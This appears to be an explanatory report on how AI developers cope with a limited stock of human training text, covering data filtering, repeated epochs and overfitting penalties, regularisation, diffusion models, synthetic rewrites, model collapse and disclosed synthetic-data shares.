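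The choice of benchmark also affected the result. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Programming tests might rank the datasets differently. Patel and Han also carefully tuned only the main training setting, the learning rate, so the figure for models is less certain than its error bars show.

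Even if the factor of 12 holds for large models, developers cannot count on another improvement of that size, because most of the datasets are different selections from the same Common Crawl, and better selection adds no new text.

### The trade between quality and quantity

A stricter filter raises the average quality of a dataset but makes it smaller. If a filter keeps 10 trillion of 100 trillion tokens, training on 60 trillion tokens takes six passes through the filtered data. Without the filter, the same training run would end before completing one pass.

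Filters this strict are common. The general filter in the Apple comparison is the classifier from DCLM, an open dataset project. According to *Recycling the Web* (2025), the classifier keeps the top 10% of text that has already passed the rules against junk. The full DCLM pipeline turns 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl into 3.8 trillion, so a training run of 60 trillion tokens would need 16 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for about four epochs is nearly as good as training on new text, though according to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), that number of epochs grows with the training budget per parameter.

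Ai2 tested this tradeoff by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the text as often as a run of 4.51 trillion tokens would have to. The table shows how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, measured in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Selection | Average repeats | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
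| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Graded repetition | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

No single cutoff was best for everything. The strictest one helped with mathematics and hurt on general questions. Ai2 got much better results by repeating good documents more often than mediocre ones. If x is a document's rank by quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the number of repeats is zero below x = 0.4 and otherwise

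C (x − 0.4)^p e^(λ(x − 0.4))

Ai2 chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that the total matched its token target and the top 5% of documents appeared at most seven times on average.

Strict filters also narrow the range of subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, takes 48% of its documents from its three largest topics, compared with 27% for the CuraWeb dataset. Li and colleagues, who developed CuraWeb, trained models with 3 billion parameters on both. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the CuraWeb model scored 47.2%. The two datasets differ in more than breadth, but the result suggests that a filter for educational style can discard a lot of knowledge.

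The best cutoff probably depends on the size of the training run. Apple's researchers trained more than 500 models and estimated that the best filter keeps the top 3% of text for a run of 10²⁰ operations and the top 30% for a run of 10²³. They saw this pattern even when no text was repeated, so repetition cannot be the only reason for it. However, their runs stopped at about 10²² operations, so the 10²³ figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments in which the researchers found no clear trend once they allowed for noise.

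### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a large enough training run needs a filter at all. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the tokens, a standard set of junk-removal rules called RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many epochs and compared the lowest loss each version could reach, regardless of compute.

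With small compute budgets, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A model with 15 million parameters never did as well when trained on it as when trained on most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three collections of cleaned or educational text, so for these larger models the raw web was better even for predicting the kind of text that filters try to keep.

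Because 2.1% of such a small sample is only about 14 million tokens, too few to train any model well, the group repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. The unfiltered sample still did better.

The researchers also added junk text on purpose. Strings of random letters made small models worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Web documents with their words in random order helped a model with 330 million parameters if it trained for long enough. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large model can learn from that.

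Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the data contains several unrelated patterns, some useful and some junk, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and so on, and a model can represent only r of them. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

A small model keeps only the r strongest patterns, so common junk can displace a useful but rare one. Once r is at least the number of patterns, the model keeps them all and the junk does no harm.

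This applies only to junk that a model can distinguish from good text. False statements in ordinary prose are different, because a model that is often trained on text saying the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects and found that documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This gives some reassurance about accidental errors, but not about deliberately poisoned data.

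Larger collections need much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch on 670 million unfiltered tokens to outperform a model trained on the RefinedWeb version, three epochs on 2 billion tokens, and ten on 10 billion. Larger models need fewer epochs. By extrapolating both trends, the group projects that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the Common Crawl collection would give better results than training on the RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ operations.

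That is about 2,000 times the largest training run the group cites, and ten times a forecast it quotes for 2030. The projection assumes either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the collection. With C ≈ 6ND, the first assumption implies a model with 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes, while the second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both runs would use the same compute, and both projections extend results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The experiments also used only dense models, and the small samples contained fewer duplicates than the full web.

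For the next few years, developers still have good reason to filter, because filtering saves compute. But the experiments suggest that they should loosen their filters as budgets grow, starting with the rules that remove technical pages. Looser filters would enlarge the usable stock of text. If developers could use all of Epoch AI's 510 trillion raw tokens, and repeat them two to five times, the effective stock would be about 1,000 to 2,500 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. With demand growing 2.3-fold a year, that would postpone exhaustion by roughly one and a half to two and a half years.

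## Training repeatedly on the same text

Developers can replace some new text by repeating old text. How much they can replace depends on how quickly the benefit shrinks with each repetition, and on how many repetitions it takes before more of them make the model worse.

### How much repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that most later work builds on. It replaces D, the number of training tokens in the basic scaling law, with an effective number D′. This is the amount of new text that would lower the loss equally:

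D′ = U + kU(1 − e^(−R/k))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and k is a fitted constant of about 15. In the formula, each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, about 6% when k = 15.

Four epochs mean R = 3, so

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7U

Four passes over a trillion tokens would therefore be worth about 3.7 trillion new tokens. Eight passes would be worth 6.6 times the unique data, and sixteen passes 10.5 times. As the number of passes grows, their total value approaches a limit of 16 times the unique data.

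A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. The group trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion tokens of new text, and an identical model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Repetition raised the loss by only 0.5%.

### When more epochs do harm

Under this formula, another epoch always helps at least a little. In practice, the loss on unseen text eventually rises as the model memorises its training text, a problem known as overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their own runs, including runs of 44 epochs, and acknowledged that their formula leaves it out. In the experiments for *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, about a quarter of the repeated runs with a single-pass counterpart ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text, a result that no value of k can produce.

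Lovelace and colleagues keep the basic scaling law and add a penalty for overfitting. Their simplest version has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × R × N/U

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, so repeated text counts in full towards the third term. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, since a larger model can memorise more and a smaller dataset contains less to memorise.

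The group fitted the law by training models of nine sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The runs that repeated data covered a narrower range. At standard settings, they used models of 25 million to 500 million parameters and 50 million to 800 million unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The fitted value of P was 0.023.

The table applies the fitted constants to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The total includes 2.495 from the model's size and the unavoidable loss, and repetition does not change that amount.

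| Epochs | Loss from limited text | Overfitting penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.901 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.029 | 3.569 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.086 | 3.358 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.202 | 3.274 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.432 | 3.357 |

Training for sixteen epochs gives almost the same loss as training for four, but uses four times the compute. The best number of epochs is about eight, or about three for a model with a billion parameters trained on the same text.

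The one-constant law explains 95% of the variation in loss among the group's repeated runs, compared with 58% for the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. A four-constant version, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, explains 99%. For the model in the table, this version gives a penalty of 0.135 at eight epochs instead of 0.202, but the best number of epochs stays close to eight.

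*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* reports a similar result for a separate set of models with 23 to 361 million parameters. The extra loss from repetition, compared with new text, was nearly proportional to R × N/U. This quantity explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate fewer epochs. With the unique text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When larger models received proportionally more web text, the best number stayed at about 4. Within the range of these experiments, a developer who enlarges the model and the dataset together therefore has little reason to cut the number of epochs.

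Overtrained models tolerate more repetition. The same experiments give the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This is about 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300. At every training length, a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text.

The effect of repetition also depends on the content and order of the text. Code is more predictable than prose, and models overfit to it sooner. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for twelve epochs instead of one gave a better result for web text but a much worse result for GitHub code. Developers of coding agents may therefore be able to repeat their most useful text fewer times. Repeats also need to be spread out. Showing the model each portion of a dataset several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by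 as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

### Larger models or more epochs

A developer with a fixed amount of text can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train for more epochs. To compare three laws, Lovelace and colleagues calculated the best combination of model size and epochs under each law, then trained a model with that combination. They used the four-constant version of their own law. The table gives each model's perplexity on unseen text, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

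| Unique tokens | Operations | Basic scaling law | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.31 (280M parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500M, 7 epochs) | 22.90 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 18.95 (390M, 8 epochs) | 18.65 (550M, 6 epochs) | 18.48 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.44 (700M, 10 epochs) | 19.34 (950M, 7 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

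With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made the models worse under both older laws. The extra compute helped only when it went into a much larger model and fewer epochs. The model with 2.2 billion parameters was larger than any in the fitted data, so its result is evidence that the newer law can extrapolate slightly beyond that data. The differences on benchmarks were smaller. The three models in the last row needed an average of 1.38, 1.40 and 1.34 bits per byte to predict the correct answers across 19 tests.

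Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this advice to an error in the 2023 formula's constants. These came from the Chinchilla experiments and explained only 71% of the variation among the group's own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99%, and with them the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

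One result still supports the older advice. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, Muennighoff and colleagues got a lower loss from a model 27% smaller than the one the basic law favoured. That run used several hundred times as much compute as the tests in the table. It also had far more text per parameter, which under the newer law reduces the penalty for extra epochs.

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) use an overfitting penalty that depends on the size of the model and the amount of unique text, but not on the number of epochs. They measure the lowest loss at any point in training, whereas Lovelace and colleagues measure it at the end. A developer who saves copies of the model during training can go back to the best one, so extra epochs waste compute but do no lasting harm. Bryant and Liu's law also caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing,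 while the basic law gives an infinite loss as the amount of text approaches zero. Their law had the lowest prediction error in 16 of 18 tests on larger runs or datasets than those used to fit it. It can also include the price of data, and as text becomes more expensive, the cheapest plan uses less text and more epochs.

### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Developers can shift the point at which repetition does harm by using regularisation, a family of methods that make memorising harder. The simplest is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so only patterns that the data keeps reinforcing produce large values. The usual setting is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 cuts P by about 70%.

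Strong weight decay gives a higher loss when the model sees each token only once. The group calculated that, with 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay becomes worthwhile above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best model with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 at the standard setting.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get from a fixed dataset with unlimited compute, using 200 million tokens for most experiments. With the usual weight decay, the best loss they could reach was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for these two sizes was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay tuned, loss kept falling as models got larger.

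They then built an ensemble by training several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and document order, and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the group's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that each model happens to learn different features of the text, so the average draws on more of them.

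Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much unique text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Models they trained | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times (one model, 1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times (five models, 1.4 billion parameters each) | 5.17 times |

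The figures in the right-hand column are extrapolated from fitted curves. For ensembles, the group extended one set of curves to infinitely many models, then a second set to infinitely large models. The figures for models that were actually trained are more reliable.

An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one. To avoid this, the group trained a single small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. This does not show whether synthetic text can replace repetition more generally, because models can also produce synthetic text by rewriting documents.

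Another approach is to change the text slightly each time the model sees it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with a random share of the tokens replaced by a blank marker. The model still had to predict the original next token each time. The training loss was

L(intact text) + λ × L(masked text)

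where λ sets how much the masked copy counts. This helped even with strong weight decay. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317.

Xu and colleagues estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. That figure also comes from extending curves to infinitely large models. The most striking benchmark result, a 10-point gain in accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, is weaker than it looks because accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

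Other changes to the text may help more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Without changes to the text, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, while masking 15% lowered it only to 3.910. Random tokens may be harder to handle than masks because the model has to detect them from context. The best combination, which also included reading text backwards and predicting tokens further ahead, lowered the minimum to 3.805. However, these experiments used a weight decay of only 0.033, and stronger weight decay might have achieved part of the same gain.

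### The dispute over diffusion models

Most language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the remaining text on both sides. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same prediction task twice.

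Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). They fitted the 2023 formula for effective data to the diffusion models and got k ≈ 500, compared with about 15 for next-token models. By that formula, training a diffusion model for 100 epochs would be worth about as much as one epoch on 91 times as much unique data. With 100 million unique tokens, the best next-token model was trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500.

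*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) found a similar advantage in larger runs. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens performed about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. In the largest comparison, a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model did better on programming tests.

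The main objection is that the next-token models in these comparisons had too little protection against overfitting. Xu and colleagues note that both groups used the standard weight decay of 0.1. They repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and models of 257 million parameters. At the standard setting, the diffusion model had a lower loss than the next-token model, 3.60 compared with 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42. The remaining gap does not show that next-token models are better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss.

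*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with 600-million-parameter models trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for an ordinary next-token model. A next-token model with randomly masked inputs scored 48.0%, so masking accounts for nearly all the difference. Dropout, which sets some of a model's internal values to zero at random during training, raised the next-token model's score to 51.3%.

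Ni and colleagues also tried dropout and noisy inputs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The disagreement is therefore about how carefully each group tuned its next-token models. The experiments with stronger regularisation support the sceptics, but they used much less text than the 10 billion tokens of Python, so it is still unclear whether diffusion keeps an advantage at that size.

Prabhudesai and colleagues cite estimates that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss in a single pass over new text. The extra compute may be worthwhile when text is scarce, but weight decay and dropout require almost none.

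### From small experiments to frontier runs

All of these experiments are tiny compared with the training of a leading model. Most repeated less than 4 billion unique tokens, and even Muennighoff and colleagues repeated only tens of billions. DeepSeek's 33-trillion-token run for its larger V4 model used about 300,000 times as much compute as the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues.

The best number of epochs for a frontier model depends on extrapolation, though the existence of overfitting and the benefit of strong weight decay for small models on scarce text do not. Epoch AI's forecast includes a run in which a model with 15 trillion parameters trains on all 300 trillion tokens of usable text. With the standard constants from Lovelace and colleagues, a second epoch of that run would lower the loss by 0.0008 through extra training and raise it by 0.0012 through overfitting, so one epoch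 would be best. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data give a larger benefit from extra training and put the best number between two and three. Adding the 70% cut in P from strong weight decay raises it to about six.

This uncertainty affects the forecast of when text will run out. Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens already include the factor of 2 to 5 for repetition. If repetition added nothing at that scale, the stock would shrink to between 60 and 150 trillion tokens and, with demand growing 2.3-fold a year, run out about one to two years earlier. A data-efficiency gain of 3.75 times, if it held for frontier models, would postpone exhaustion by about a year and a half. Masking, with a gain of 1.3 times, would postpone it by about four months. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more text, because the curves for their methods fall at similar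 rates. But they fitted each curve to only four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

The experiments are closer to real conditions for specialised text. Ni and colleagues point out that clinical records, robot logs and text in less common languages often amount to less than a billion tokens. But developers usually add such data to a model already trained on general text, while the scaling laws above describe training from scratch.

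Kim and colleagues tested this with an existing model of 3 billion parameters and a set of mathematical text. After one pass over 4 billion tokens with the usual settings, the model averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests. Smaller training batches raised this to 34.5%, repeating the text raised it to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%. Strong weight decay did not help. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, from which the group reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure is probably too high, because the model trained on the full text used the original batch size and would probably also have gained from smaller batches. Still, a team building an agent for a narrow field could get considerably more from a small collection of documents by changing its training methods before paying for more text.

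## Synthetic text and the risk of degradation

Developers who run short of human text can also have a model write more. They do this in several ways, which differ in where new information can come from:

- In rewriting, a model restates a human document in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the document, although the rewriter can add things it learned elsewhere.
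- In distillation, a weaker model trains on text that a stronger model wrote from its own knowledge. The weaker model can gain whatever the stronger one learned from other data.
- In self-training, a model trains on its own output without anyone checking or selecting it first. This adds no information about the world, and each round adds random errors.

An outside check can bring new information into self-training. For example, if a program runs a model's code and keeps only the code that works, the results are information the model did not have.

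### A scaling law for rewritten text

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, extended the basic scaling law to training sets that mix original and rewritten documents:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(f) + F

Here f is the rewrite fraction, the share of training tokens that are rewrites. F is the repetition penalty from Lovelace and colleagues. It applies only when training repeats the original text, and it weakens as rewrites replace the repeats.

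The main change is that E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, now depends on f. A perfect predictor trained on a mixture learns to imitate the mixture, so it does best when the mixture resembles the test text. The group's formula is

E(f) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)f) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)f)

λₙ is the share of the test text that original documents cover better, and λₛ is the share that rewrites cover better. ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first share compared with original documents, and ρₛ measures how well original documents cover the second share compared with rewrites. The first logarithm is the cost of removing original text, and the second is the benefit of adding rewrites. If the two sources did not overlap at all, both ρ's would be zero, and E(f) would be lowest at

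f = λₛ / (λₙ + λₛ)

The best fraction therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do. The law assumes that rewrites change only this minimum loss and that extra parameters and tokens help as much as before.

Rewrites also cost compute. A rewriter with Nᵣ parameters needs about 2Nᵣ operations to read each token of the source and another 2Nᵣ to write each token of the new version. If the two versions are equally long, the total is

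C = 6ND + 4NᵣfD

If the rewriter is as large as the target model and f = 0.3, rewriting adds 4 × 0.3 / 6, or 20%, to the training compute. A small rewriter adds much less. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter.

### Rewrites from an outside model

Roberts and colleagues first studied the case where original text is plentiful. They used educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu and existing rewrites of those pages by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each rewrite was a mathematics explanation, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial. They trained models on mixes with eleven different fractions of rewritten text and measured the models' loss on Paloma, which contains text from 16 sources, including Wikipedia, social media and code.

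The estimated best fraction rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². One reason is that the rewriter stayed the same size while the target models grew, so rewriting used a smaller share of the compute. For a target model with 22 billion parameters, rewriting added less than 2% to the compute.

To test the forecast, the group trained four models of that size using about 10²² operations each, with rewrite fractions of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The model with 32% did best, with an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for original text alone. Its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

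This model also had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. A rewriter's quality therefore does not strictly limit the model that learns from it. But the model trained only on original text also beat the rewriter on six sources, so rewrites account for only some of the ten. The rewriter's average loss was still slightly lower, at 0.972.

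Part of the gain came from distillation. About a third of the average improvement came from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages, and SmolLM2 had trained on far more code than FineWeb-Edu contains. On tests of code and mathematics, the best fraction rose to 100%. The models learned these subjects more easily from what SmolLM2 had learned than from the original web pages.

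Other experiments suggest that the rewriter's knowledge matters less for general text. Roberts and colleagues cite work by Maini and colleagues in which the benefit of a larger rewriter levelled off at around 3 billion parameters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewritten web pages with textbook-style text that a model composes itself. According to Roberts and colleagues' summary, the best mixtures that included rewritten pages contained about 30% of them, and training on rewritten pages alone was worse than training on the original web text.

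Pure distillation also has diminishing returns. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, which the same paper cites, a 123-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical text to train much smaller models, and the gains levelled off after about 300 billion tokens.

### Rewrites from a model trained on the same text

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with a fixed set of 5 billion tokens and target models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the same text, then taught it the four styles with 4,000 sample rewrites from a much stronger model. The samples totaled only 7 million tokens, so they could add little outside knowledge.

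At every model size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best run on original text alone, however many epochs that run used. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with compute for three epochs to 71% with compute for 24. At the larger budget, training only on repeated original text ended with a loss of 1.512, after a low of 1.241. The mixture with 71% rewritten text reached about 1.165.

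By the cost formula, that mixture contained just under five passes over the original text and about 11.5 tokens of rewrites for each original token. Five passes is close to the about four that earlier experiments found nearly as good as new text. The developer can then use the remaining compute to train on new versions of each document instead of repeating the originals further.

The rewrites can't have contained many new facts, because the rewriter had learned almost everything from the same 5 billion tokens. They probably helped because each version used different words, which made it harder for the model to lower its loss by memorising exact sentences. Masking and random tokens make memorisation harder too, but a rewrite also rearranges the facts.

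The advantage of rewrites may be smaller in other conditions. On question-answering tests, original text alone was best for the 3-billion-parameter model at up to six epochs' worth of compute. Rewrites also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM text. They tuned their main training settings on a small model with 2.5 billion tokens, so settings chosen for heavy repetition might have narrowed the gap. Five billion tokens is also far fewer than the trillions in a full pretraining set.

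### Model collapse

When a model rewrites human text, each synthetic document is based on a human one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens without that connection, when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. They call the resulting degradation model collapse. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output looks little like the original data and usually varies much less.

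Some of the error comes from models that cannot represent the data exactly and from imperfect training methods. But collapse can happen even without these problems, because every generation learns from a finite sample, which leaves things out.

As a simple example, suppose we draw 100 random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. We calculate their mean and variance, use these to define a new normal distribution, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat.

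The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average 99% of the true variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but it does not prevent collapse. A few runs with very high variance keep the average at 1 while the variance shrinks in most runs. The median variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds and to 0.004% after 1,000. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected estimate.

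The mean drifts too. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) considers the case where the variance stays at 1 and each round re-estimates only the mean from n samples. After T rounds, the expected squared error of the mean is T/n. After 100 rounds of 100 samples each, the mean is typically off by one standard deviation of the original data.

Larger samples slow this degradation. If the first round starts at n samples and the number doubles each round, the squared error never exceeds 2/n, even though all the data after the first round is synthetic. Xu, He and Cheng show that, in general, the sample has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, which soon becomes expensive.

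Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast collapse happens. For a normal distribution, the number of training rounds before collapse is roughly proportional to the number of samples in each round. For text, the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, one that occurred ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive.

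With trillions of tokens per generation, sampling error alone would therefore take an enormous number of generations to erase common words and phrases, but rare facts are at risk much sooner. Real models also make errors that these calculations leave out, so they may degrade faster.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more typical text, but also some text that the first model would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the output probably favoured typical text from the first round.

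### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old training data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens when new synthetic data replaces the existing data in each round with what happens when it is added to everything collected so far.

They proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If e is the error of the first model, which trains only on real data, the error of the model in round n is

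ne

when each round replaces the data, and

e(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

when the data accumulates. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and about 1.64 times in the second. However many rounds follow, the second figure stays below π²/6, or about 1.645. The error stays bounded because the synthetic data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point, which reduces its contribution to the squared error to 1/i².

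Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Loss rose from round to round when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. The original text was a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments did not test whether accumulating data preserves the variety of human writing.

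Even when the error is bounded, it can be larger than that of a model trained only on the real data, by up to 64% in the regression example. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same objection, citing results in which the final model trained on accumulated synthetic data was worse than one trained on real data alone.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that, in a regression setting, adding data can stop improving a model when as little as 1% of the training set is synthetic. If the synthetic data has a consistent error, a larger dataset with the same proportion of synthetic data does not dilute it. In the paper's experiments, larger models could make the problem worse. This result is compatible with the one from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error can stay bounded without continuing to fall.

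Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

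Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, and his colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers throw away all their earlier data. But they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. Losing them could matter for agents, whose work includes unusual error messages and uncommon software, yet it might barely change a model's average loss on ordinary text.

Distillation from a fixed teacher avoids the runaway feedback. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all its information comes from stable sources. A model distilled from a fixed teacher still inherits the teacher's mistakes, but they do not grow with each round.

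### Synthetic text in recent models

Several developers have disclosed how much synthetic text they use in pretraining. The table gives their figures, with shares calculated from the token counts.

| Model | Developer | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 15.6 trillion | None | 0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 55% |
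| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 25 trillion | At least 2.1 trillion | 8% or more |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 17 trillion | More than 8 trillion | 47% or more |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | K2 Team | 15.1 trillion | About 10 trillion | 66% |
| Baguettotron | Pleias | 0.2 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 100% |

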